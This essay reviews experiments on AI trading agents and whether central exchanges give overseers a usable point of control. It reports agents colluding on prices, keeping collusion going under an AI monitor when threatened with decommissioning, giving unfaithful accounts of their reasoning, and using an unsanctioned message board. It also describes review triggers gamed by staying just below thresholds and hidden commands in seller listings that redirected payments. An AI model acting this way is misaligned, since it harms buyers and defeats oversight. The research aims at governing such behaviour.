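They could close more of it if they were free to choose a partner, make a second offer or talk to several sellers at once. Those freedoms are the main reason to think that agents might bargain better than people. Chupilkin's rules exclude all of them, so the experiment compares exchanges with about the weakest form of bargaining.

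Someone who checked only the prices of completed deals would miss this weakness and conclude that bargaining worked best. Bargained prices were closer to the market-clearing range than prices under any other rules, but the agents made only 1.9 trades per period when bargaining, compared with 2.6 in the call market.

In the posted markets, the side that set the price received the smaller share of the gains. Buyers received 84% when sellers posted prices and 14% when buyers did. Chupilkin suggests that the posting side made its offers attractive to get them accepted. If sellers' agents made similarly generous offers on real platforms, shoppers would benefit, though firms would presumably notice and change their agents' instructions.

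The experiment used one set of values, short instructions and no real money, and newer models have since replaced all four models it tested. Chupilkin presents the results as evidence that rules matter and warns against treating them as fixed facts about how language models trade.

### Agents that haggle by the cent

Each agent in Chupilkin's continuous double auction had only one turn per period, which left it little chance to correct a bad offer. Struski, Swistak and colleagues gave their agents many more turns in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which human traders who knew only their own price limits soon settled near the market-clearing price.

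The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. It clears at $2.00 with six trades. A round lasts up to 300 turns. On each turn, software picks a random agent that hasn't traded yet, and the agent can improve on the best bid or ask, accept the other side's best price, or do nothing. Struski and colleagues ran all five rounds ten times with each model.

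| Traders | Trades in the last round | Average price in the last round | Typical distance from $2.00 in the last round | Share of possible gains, worst and best rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 36% to 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 58% to 83% |
| People in 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

None of the AI markets fully reached the competitive outcome, and only those with GPT-5.4 mini agents moved steadily towards it. The agents mostly improved on each other's offers by one cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap that way takes about 100 turns, a third of the round. Gemini's agents typically accepted a price once the gap was down to about 50 cents. GPT-5.4's agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before then.

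This isn't necessarily poor reasoning, since the agents' instructions were to maximize profit, with no guidance on how much profit to risk for a better chance of trading. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades, but they argue that slowness is itself a drawback. That is certainly true for a perishable good like computing time.

GPT-5.4's agents also gave away too much in their opening offers. Once one side of the market had made the first offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit. A buyer willing to pay $2.75 would bid $2.75, giving up its whole profit and showing everyone how eager it was. In the double-auction models described earlier, buyers bid a little below their limit and sellers ask a little above theirs, but these agents either conceded everything or fought over cents.

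The smallest model produced the best market, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. They also had no bargaining market for comparison. Their results show that an exchange can work badly for AI agents, but not whether the same agents would do better or worse bargaining in pairs.

A call market would avoid much of this trouble, because each agent names one price and a program works out the trades. Three of the four models in Chupilkin's experiment achieved more than 90% of the possible gains that way. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not, and it did better in the continuous auction. Still, an exchange built for agents might work better if it collected orders and cleared them together every few minutes instead of matching them continuously.

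Prices on an exchange can also drift as agents gain experience. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated a repeated double auction in which households trade electricity. Language-model bidders traded more at first than bidders that learned by simple trial and error, because they didn't need to experiment first. But when every trader used a language model, sellers gradually pushed prices above the level that theory predicts by exploiting buyers' poor alternatives. Prices were still drifting when the simulation ended.

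### How much the rules do by themselves

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much intelligence a double auction needs from its traders by replacing people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and asks. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes two versions of these programs. Those that could trade at a loss performed poorly. Preventing buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking below their cost brought the market close to 100% of the possible gains.

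The GPU buyers from earlier help explain why. A program whose limit is $3.00 picks its bid at random between zero and $3.00, so it bids more than $2.00 a third of the time. A program with a limit of $2.20 does so one time in eleven. The buyer with the higher limit is therefore much more likely to get a unit, though neither program has a strategy. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure.

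Later work narrowed the claim. According to *Time Matters* (2021), a researcher named Cliff showed that random bidding matches human performance only when supply and demand respond to price about equally. It falls short, for example, when all the sellers have the same cost, as several cloud companies renting out identical chips might. Cliff's own programs, which adjusted their offers slightly in response to the market, did well in both cases. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023), a later review, also separates market outcomes that hardly depend on traders' intelligence from those that do.

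Struski and colleagues' market has symmetric supply and demand, the case where random bidding works, yet GPT-5.4 achieved at most two-thirds of the possible gains there. The comparison with random bidding isn't exact, because the two experiments had different rules and time limits. But it suggests that clever traders can undo some of what a good set of rules would achieve by itself, perhaps because they hold out for better prices, which random programs never do. In Lotfi and colleagues' electricity market, however, AI bidders initially traded more than random ones.

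Chupilkin's software also applied Gode and Sunder's restriction, lowering any bid above the buyer's value and raising any ask below the seller's cost, so some of the agents' success may be due to the software. The operator of a real exchange doesn't know traders' limits. It can enforce a maximum price that the principal sets in advance, as SF Compute does, but the principal has to set it correctly.

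### Matching without prices

For goods like the custom report on suppliers, the central alternative to bargaining is a matching procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such procedures with free negotiation. Five agents, such as job seekers, each had to find a partner among five others, such as companies. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, and no money changed hands.

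The agents negotiated for up to 30 rounds. Either software paired them at random in every round, or the job seekers chose whom to contact. Under the formal procedures, each job seeker only had to rank the companies. Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) with five patterns of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

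A matching is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance, the Gale and Shapley procedure described earlier, produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every combination. Negotiation with random partners did so at most 60% of the time. When agents chose their partners, the rate was usually below 70%, but in three combinations it reached 99% or 100%, about the same as deferred acceptance.

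The results were similar for efficiency, which means that no job seeker could get a better company without making another worse off. Letting job seekers choose in random order produced an efficient match at least 99% of the time, while negotiation with random partners did so 46% of the time at best. When negotiators could choose their partners, GPT-5.2 reached 84% to 93% under one pattern of preferences, equalling or beating two of the more complicated procedures.

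Letting agents choose their own partners therefore removed much of the disadvantage of negotiating, which supports the suspicion that Chupilkin's random pairing makes bargaining look worse than it has to. But negotiation often failed even though the agents knew everything about each other, so any of them could in principle have worked out a stable matching and proposed it to the rest. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off and might do better with it on.

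A procedure that relies on rankings also needs agents to report them honestly. Hoshino and colleagues found that the AI agents reported honestly much more often than people in similar experiments, where only 45% to 55% did so under deferred acceptance. But the agents were not always more honest under procedures that reward honesty, so theory only partly predicts how agents will behave.

Hoshino and colleagues' experiment is limited as evidence about trade because its agents had no money and could only argue. In trade, a manufacturer that badly wants a particular research agent can offer it more money, and such offers help sort out who should deal with whom.

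### Barter, money and a central hub

Imas and Krishnan asked a more basic question, whether AI agents need money at all. Each agent in their experiment starts with one good and wants another. For example, one might have apples and want chickens, a second might have chickens and want a toothbrush, and a third might have a toothbrush and want apples. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, so one of them has to accept a good it doesn't want and trade it on. The agents, which Imas and Krishnan describe as state-of-the-art, each took one action per round.

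Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them the success rate was below 50%. Adding a central planner helped only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The IOUs never became money, although the agents said in conversation that using money would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan created an exchange with money, where agents could make bids and offers and see the results, every agent got what it wanted, and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

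The exchange introduced money, prices and a central meeting place together, so the improvement from below 50% to 100% doesn't measure the benefit of centralizing trade alone. Separating the effects of these three changes would require a test in which agents have money but still trade in pairs. The planner's poor results suggest that a centre without money does little, so money may account for most of the gain. Prices also stayed fixed in the run with eight agents, so the exchange wasn't finding a price there, which is its most important job in Neeman and Vulkan's theory.

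Agents in real markets already have dollars and stablecoins, so they don't need to barter. The experiment is more useful as evidence about how institutions arise. Its agents understood why money would help but didn't create it, and starting an exchange requires at least as much coordination.

### What happens when agents bargain more freely

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, cars and houses, for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The study did not include an exchange for comparison.

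Stronger models got better deals, especially as sellers. DeepSeek-R1 paid 14% less when it bought from the much older GPT-3.5 than when it bought from another copy of itself. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, the price was 2% higher. On an exchange with one price for everyone, a weak agent could still set a bad limit price or miss a trade, but a stronger agent couldn't give it a worse price than others get.

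Zhu and colleagues also found support for the assumption behind the unravelling argument, that eager buyers pay more when they bargain. Buyers with more to spend settled sooner and got smaller discounts. The set-up partly explains this, because a buyer with only the wholesale price to spend needs a deep discount to complete a deal. But some agents with budgets 20% above the retail price paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget, which they had been instructed not to reveal unless necessary.

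Some agents went over their budgets, including the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 12% of cases and even OpenAI's o3 in about 3%. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but whichever model an agent uses, software outside it can refuse any payment above its limit, both on an exchange and in private trades.

Anthropic's office market, Project Deal, remains the main test with real goods. Its 69 participants had agents that could browse more than 500 listings and approach anyone. People carried out the deals from one market, and Anthropic secretly ran three more with the same people and goods. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

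For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these are large differences. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results. The goods in the mixed markets never changed hands, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so people with more at stake might pay closer attention.

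Overall, AI agents seem to bargain no worse than people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that language models and humans gained about the same in total in a bargaining game. The models made generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people proposed what they considered fair and were refused more often. Programs built specifically for the game gained the most, even though their aggressive offers often failed.

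An experiment at Microsoft makes it seem less likely that AI agents could match an exchange by bargaining with hundreds of sellers at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a platform with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about menus and services, receives proposals and pays for one. The platform runs search and payments but has no common price.

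When the search returned the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With 100 ordinary search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its customers' results.

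Agents also took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. In a call market, bidding early gives no such advantage.

Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put false awards, invented reviews and hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating business when it used hidden commands. Sellers have less opportunity to manipulate agents through an order book because an order contains little besides a price and a quantity. This only helps with standard goods, since an agent shopping for a research report has to read what sellers write about themselves.

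The newest of these models is about a year old, and it looks like better models could overcome the difficulty with long lists. If they do, the question is again how close bargaining can come to the exchange price.

### Whether agents would choose the exchange

The evidence on performance favours central clearing over bargaining between random partners, but it is much less clear when agents can choose their partners or when the exchange matches orders continuously. Nobody seems to have compared a call market with the strongest form of bargaining, in which agents with private values choose their partners, negotiate over price and make repeated offers.

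Better overall performance on an exchange wouldn't show that agents would choose to trade there. If the exchange price in Chupilkin's market were 67.50 and bargaining pairs split their gains equally, the four less eager traders would at first prefer to bargain, like the $2.20 buyer in the GPU example. The unravelling argument depends on the four eager traders leaving bargaining first.

For that to happen, the eager traders have to know that they would do better on an exchange. The people in Project Deal couldn't tell that a weaker agent was costing them money, and an agent that has only bargained may not know what the exchange price would have been. Somebody also has to send the agents to an exchange, since two agents that negotiate directly are already bargaining. Aldridge calls agent markets "bilateral by default" for this reason.

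None of these experiments let agents choose between an exchange and bargaining, and possibly no published experiment does. The closest evidence is from Kugler and colleagues' experiment, in which the most eager human traders left for the central market.

A test with AI agents could start from Chupilkin's market with three copies of each trader, 24 in all. In every period, each agent would learn its value or cost and then choose to enter a call market, bargain or wait. For bargaining to be a real alternative, agents would have to be able to choose their partners, hold several conversations at once and make repeated offers. In two further versions, the experimenters would send all the agents to the exchange or have them all bargain, to measure how well each method works separately from how often agents choose it.

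The theories make different predictions for this market. If Neeman and Vulkan are right, buyers with values of 100 and 90 and sellers with costs of 30 and 45 should leave bargaining first. The buyers at 70 and the sellers at 65 should follow, and those who remain should have no worthwhile trades left. In Idem's model, less eager traders would stay in bargaining and keep making deals with each other. To test Peivandi and Vohra's argument, the experimenters could let any agent invite a few others to a side venue with its own rules, and see whether such groups form more often when the market has eight traders instead of 24.

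The experimenters would need to test separately how the exchange starts. Some runs could begin with traders already on the exchange, and others with it empty. In a third version, a single instruction could send all the agents from one supplier to the exchange together. If an empty exchange stays empty until that instruction arrives, the suppliers' decisions will affect where trade goes more than the exchange's quality will. The experimenters could also raise the exchange's fee until traders leave, which would show how much the exchange is worth to them.

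Random programs like Gode and Sunder's should also trade in some runs, to separate the effects of the rules from those of the agents' intelligence. The two venues should have neutral names, because language models are trained on a lot of economics writing and might choose a venue just because it is called an exchange. In some runs, people should choose the venue after seeing their agents' results, since the choice may be theirs in real markets.

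## Does a central venue give overseers a usable point of control?

If agents gave up bargaining and one exchange came to handle most of the trade in computing time, every order on it would pass through the operator's computers before becoming a deal. The best argument for using an exchange for oversight is that the operator could then do several things that securities and futures exchanges already do and that nobody can easily do in a market of private deals.

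### What an exchange operator can do

The operator starts by deciding who may trade. American stock exchanges admit brokers rather than the public, and each broker has to know its customers and answer for the orders it passes on. An exchange for agents could likewise require a firm to prove who it is, register its agents and accept responsibility for what they do. An investigator could then trace any agent back to its principal. Mastercard has a similar registration rule for agents, which must register before they pay.

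The operator also logs every order, including cancelled ones. Cancelled orders matter because some traders use them to deceive. Suppose an agent has 50 node-hours to sell. It posts bids for 500 node-hours at $17.40, with no intention of buying. Other agents see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $17.60. The agent sells its 50 node-hours at that price and cancels its bids. Traders call this spoofing, and American law has banned it in futures markets since 2010. A list of completed trades would show only an ordinary sale.

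With a complete log, the operator can look for patterns across traders, such as two accounts selling the same hours back and forth to make a price look real, or five sellers raising their asks one after another. In a market of private deals, no single trader would see either pattern.

The operator can also limit how much any one trader holds. Futures exchanges do this to stop a trader from buying enough of a good to control its price. An exchange for computing time might bar any company from reserving more than a tenth of next month's machines. The limit works only if the operator knows which accounts belong to the same company, because a company could otherwise spread its orders over a hundred agents.

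If an agent breaks the rules, or a thief takes it over, the exchange's operator can suspend it by cancelling its open orders and refusing new ones. This cuts the agent off from every seller on the exchange at once. In a bilateral market, someone would have to find and warn each seller.

Finally, the operator can change the rules for everyone. In Struski and colleagues' double auction, GPT-5.4's agents moved a cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had closed the gap between bids and asks. An exchange that required steps of at least ten cents would cut the number of turns needed to close it to about a tenth, whichever models the traders used.

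### The database behind American stock markets

No single operator can do all of this for American shares, because they trade on many exchanges and private venues. In May 2010, share prices crashed and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators needed months to work out what had happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2012 with Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

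The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records each order for listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives it until its execution or cancellation, including every change to the order and every venue it reaches. Each entry includes a time and a code for the customer. Brokers and exchanges have to synchronize their clocks so that investigators can put events at different venues in the right order. Dark pools, which hide orders from other traders, also report to the CAT. Firms generally have until the next morning to send their data, so regulators can use it to reconstruct a manipulation but not to stop one in progress.

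Doherty (2026), in *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*, calls the database controversial, and much of the controversy is about money. The CAT costs well over $100 million a year to run. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, which had let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers.

The other dispute is about privacy. A single database that links people to all their trades is an attractive target for hackers, and critics object to the government watching investors who aren't suspected of wrongdoing. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators who spot a suspicious pattern now have to ask the broker for the customer's identity, which makes tracing slower but still possible.

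In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of the Consolidated Audit Trail from 29 exchanges and associations, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Congress would fund the system, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. The proposal would rescind Rule 613, Newsroom America reports. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, supports direct SEC control (Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)). The SEC will take comments until January 25, 2027.

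The CAT gives regulators one record of a market that has many venues, so central record-keeping doesn't require a central exchange. The CAT's codes link an order to the customer behind it. A version for agents would also need to link the order to the agent that placed it, because investigators would want to know which model the agent ran on, what its instructions were, and how many other agents were running on the same model.

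### Building oversight into the rules

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) favors removing the reward for bad behavior over relying on surveillance, which requires an operator to catch each offender. The paper uses the term "market core" for the rules that decide how orders enter, match and wait. It argues that alignment, which usually means making an AI system act as people intend, depends partly on these rules, because agents that adapt will learn to do whatever the rules make profitable.

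Their main example is speed. An exchange that matches orders continuously serves whoever comes first. When news changes the value of an hour on a chip, the fastest agent can buy from sellers who haven't yet updated their asks, so firms spend money to be faster than each other. If the exchange instead clears orders in batches, as a call market does, an agent gains nothing by arriving a millisecond earlier within a batch, so nobody has to detect or punish racing.

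Inverso and colleagues want designers to specify the market's core mathematically so that they can prove how it behaves. They treat orders as resources that react with each other. A compatible bid and ask combine into a trade, a better offer blocks a worse one, and unmatched orders stay for later. A designer could then try to prove that the market always follows its priority rules, or that it never comes to rest while a bid still exceeds an ask. Simulations can't prove this because they cover only some of the possible sequences of orders.

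Such proofs would cover the rules but not how traders behave under them. Inverso and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that manipulation and strategic delay arise from how agents respond to the rules. They offer no experiment with AI agents, so their proposal rests mostly on the record of financial markets.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a much broader plan in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialized agents that buy each other's skills, rather than in one system that its developer could test. But they also think such a network could be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can watch transactions more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a model.

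The plan has four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. Under the market rules, an agent and any agents it helped create would each need an unforgeable cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner before it could trade. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and could use only the tools that role requires. Before a risky task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Each log entry would include a digest of the previous one, so nobody could alter an old entry without detection. The plan also includes trading halts and a partial barrier between the agents' market and the rest of the economy.

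Stopping an agent may not stop all the work on its task, because it may already have passed parts of the task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to be able to track and stop the delegated work as well.

They also expect agents to learn what triggers a review. If the threshold is 100 orders a minute, a capable agent may send 99. To make this harder, they suggest keeping some triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This is compatible with Inverso and colleagues' call for transparent rules, because an exchange can publish how it matches orders without revealing its surveillance methods.

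Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need to be developed. They also point out that safety checks take computing power and time, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They suggest certifying safer agents so customers will pay more for them, but this works only if customers care about the certificate.

### What an order log leaves out

The log entry for 1,000 GPU-hours shows the price, the time and the accounts, but not whether the buyer used the machines to design a drug or to break into a bank. If the manufacturer bought its report on suppliers through a central venue, the log would show a $40 payment but not whether the research agent had invented its findings.

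Some technical standards for agents widen this gap. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. An agent advertises what it can do but doesn't have to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. Companies like this because it keeps their agents' workings private, but it also makes the work harder to check and liability harder to assign.

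Financial regulators have a similar problem, since an order for shares doesn't show why the trader placed it. They use trading records to decide whose emails and files to demand. Agents can leave much fuller records than people do. Tomašev and colleagues want standardized logs that include an agent's prompts, its use of tools and the state of its environment. The agent's owner could keep these logs and hand them over only when an investigator asked, so the exchange wouldn't have to store traders' confidential information.

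That would help after the harm is done. To prevent it, an overseer needs to know about purpose or quality beforehand, which an exchange can't easily find out. The cloud company whose machines are running the break-in is more likely to notice it than the exchange that matched the order.

### Whether traders would leave a watched venue

Traders often have good reasons not to show their orders. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) compares an exchange with a visible order book (a "lit" exchange), a dark pool that matches orders the same way but hides them until they trade, and an auction that clears orders in batches. Under certain conditions, traders as a group gain most from the dark pool and least from the batch auction.

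The visible book does worse because traders react to it. Someone who sees few orders may wait for more, while someone who sees a long queue may rush in at a worse price. Both are trying to get ahead of other traders, and the resulting delays benefit nobody overall. Traders in a dark pool can't see the book, so they can't time their orders this way. In a simulation with 20,000 traders, total gains were 17% higher in the dark pool than on the lit exchange, and 52% higher on the lit exchange than in the batch auction.

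Batch auctions do badly mainly because everyone has to wait. If orders clear every T minutes, the average wait is T/2, so the total cost of waiting is:

average cost per minute × T/2 × number of traders

This seems to count against the call market, which did so well in Chupilkin's experiment, but how much depends on how urgent the trades are. If 1,000 agents each lose a cent for every minute they wait, clearing every ten minutes costs them 5 cents each on average, or $50 in total. That hardly matters to an agent spending $2,178 on machines it needs tomorrow, but a share trader whose information will be stale in a second has far more to lose.

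Aldridge's ranking has other limits. It holds only in a reasonably busy market where traders' valuations don't differ too much. It also assumes the cost of trading is fixed. Iyer and colleagues, whom Aldridge cites, let that cost vary with who trades where, and found that adding a dark pool can drive some traders out of both venues and reduce total gains. Aldridge is also affiliated with AbleBlox, which is developing a dark-pool design.

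European stock markets offer some evidence that traders move when rules tighten. After the European Union capped trading in dark pools, periodic auctions grew. According to Aldridge's survey of market design, the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in those auctions followed prices set elsewhere. Trade had moved to venues that looked more open but contributed little to setting prices.

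However, traders who want to hide their orders from each other don't necessarily want to hide them from the regulator. American dark pools conceal orders from other traders but report them to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). An exchange for agents could also hide orders until they trade while logging all of them for overseers. It couldn't hide every order from other traders, because dark pools rely on lit exchanges, which display orders, for their reference prices, and those prices become less informative as more trading moves off the lit exchanges.

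This does nothing to keep traders who want to avoid the overseer or who find identity checks and deposits too much trouble. They will stay only if they would get noticeably worse deals elsewhere.

### Public prices and collusion among sellers' agents

When overseers can see a price, competing sellers often can too. Sellers can collude to keep prices above the competitive level without talking to each other. Each only has to notice when a rival cuts its price and respond with its own cut, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

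Language models can behave this way without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. After each period, both agents saw both prices. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, combined profits came close to what a single owner of both products could earn. Another version, which mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, led to prices that were lower but still above the competitive level.

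The agents' notes suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. An August 2026 update of the study found similar pricing with GPT-5.2.

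Later experiments suggest this collusion is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the near future | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
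| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices rose with a third seller but fell sharply with a fourth and fifth. Using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Using a variety of models therefore doesn't guarantee competition.

The information agents receive also seems to affect how they set prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical goods, where even a slightly lower price wins all the customers. Agents that received the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to use for a while moved toward competitive prices.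 The groups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices.

In all three studies, sellers posted prices, as they do on a platform. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a double auction, which is closer to an exchange. Five buyers each valued one lot of metal at $100, and five sellers each valued it at $80. The auction ran for 30 rounds, and in some versions the sellers could message each other.

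| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Any price between $80 and $100, including $96, clears this market, because all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. The sellers took more of the gain without preventing trades that a competitive price would have allowed. Messages alone had a small effect, and the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap.

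The overseer was another AI model, and sellers knew that they could lose their license if it caught them colluding. This oversight lowered prices when the sellers were under no other pressure. More worryingly, it made almost no difference when a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that didn't keep profit margins healthy. Monitoring by an exchange may therefore have little effect on agents whose principals demand high profits.

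Collusion can also come from shared weaknesses. Aldridge describes work by Dou and colleagues on trading programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated financial market. Some programs kept their profits high by threatening to punish rivals. Others kept theirs high because they had all learned the same bias against trading aggressively, and this bias persisted even when market prices reflected information well.

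An exchange operator can respond by hiding sellers' names, delaying the publication of prices or publishing only averages, while giving overseers the complete record. It can also recruit more sellers, which would probably help the most if Keppo and colleagues' results hold in real markets. Restricting price data makes it harder for buyers to tell whether an offer is good. Blocking messages on the exchange may not stop agents from communicating, since the evaluation organization METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

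Overseers also can't rely on agents' written explanations of their reasons. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its account of how it reached its prices was unreliable. The model with the most reliable account of its reasoning also kept prices above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues add that checking an agent's model and instructions isn't enough, because the data it receives and how often it acts can also change the outcome.

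Private bargaining makes this kind of collusion harder, since sellers can't easily see each other's prices, but it also makes any collusion that does occur harder to find. An exchange gives sellers more information they can use to coordinate and gives investigators more evidence, so it is safer only if someone examines that evidence.

### Who oversees the operator

An exchange that charges a fee on each trade loses income when it suspends a busy agent. The exchange can also see everyone's orders, and may be tempted to sell some customers an advantage over others. In 2015 the SEC fined UBS over its dark pool, partly because the bank had promoted an order type mainly to fast traders, who could use it to get ahead of other customers.

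The harm can occur without an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies how to govern colluding agents, discusses a case that Affonso calls "vertical tacit collusion." A platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the same biases in shopping agents, and the strategies reinforce each other. For example, if agents tend to choose the first result, the platform can profit by selling that position, and the seller who buys it can profit by charging more. A platform that benefits from this has little reason to look for the problem.

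Tomašev and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility. Their plan needs some central infrastructure to check identities, keep logs and stop agents. A company, a government or a group of AI agents that captured this infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene, but leave open how to keep them accountable.

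Securities law partly answers this question. American securities exchanges have a legal duty to enforce the rules on their members, and the SEC supervises how they do it and reviews changes to their rules. Formal models could make this supervision easier. Inverso and colleagues cite a technical paper on the UBS case, submitted to the SEC, that argued for checking trading systems with mathematical logic. An outside body could then test whether an exchange's matching rules treat customers as advertised, without relying on the operator's description.

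Even a well-supervised system involves a choice about who holds power. If the SEC takes over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the exchanges will no longer run the database that regulators use to police them. But one government agency will hold more data about investors, and Congress will decide each year how much money the agency has to protect and use that data.

### When a venue is a real chokepoint

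An exchange is a chokepoint if so much trade passes through it that blocking activity there affects the whole market. If an exchange handles only a third of the trade in GPU-hours, an agent that it suspends can still trade elsewhere. Several exchanges could together cover enough of the market by sharing a list of suspended principals, just as American stock exchanges share the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Custom research reports are poorly suited to exchange trading, so no single venue is likely to handle much of the trade in them.

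An exchange keeps its coverage only if agents would lose by leaving. A suspended agent loses the difference between what it would gain on the exchange and what it can gain elsewhere. For Buyer 10 in the example with six traders, that difference averages 1.5 if the alternative is bargaining with random partners. The same amount limits how much the operator can burden honest traders with checks, deposits and delays before they leave. If agents learned to bargain to within a cent of the exchange price, suspension would barely punish them. Better bargaining would reduce both the need for an exchange and the operator's power over its traders.

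The operator also has to verify who the principals are, or a suspended principal can return with a new agent. This requires checking each principal's legal identity, because a cryptographic key proves only that the same key signed two orders.

Finally, the operator has to answer to someone who can read its logs, overrule its decisions and penalize it for ignoring abuse. The SEC has this role for stock exchanges, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would have it for the planned GPU futures. But American law generally doesn't require an exchange that sells goods for prompt delivery to hold the license a futures exchange needs, so an exchange for the GPUs themselves could cover most of the market and still have no comparable supervisor.

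## Does a central venue make failures rarer or larger?

An exchange that handles most of the trade in computing time gives overseers a single point of control, but it also makes nearly every buyer and seller depend on one company's computers. Three kinds of failure matter here. The exchange could break down, many traders could react to the same news in the same way and make prices collapse, or one trader could fail to meet its obligations and leave others unable to meet theirs.

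### When the venue breaks down

Suppose one exchange handles all trade in GPU-hours and is down for ten hours a year. All trade stops for those ten hours. If ten exchanges each handle a tenth of the trade, and each is down for ten hours at a different time, the market loses the same amount of trade over the year but never more than a tenth at once. It loses almost no trade if traders can switch to an exchange that is still working.

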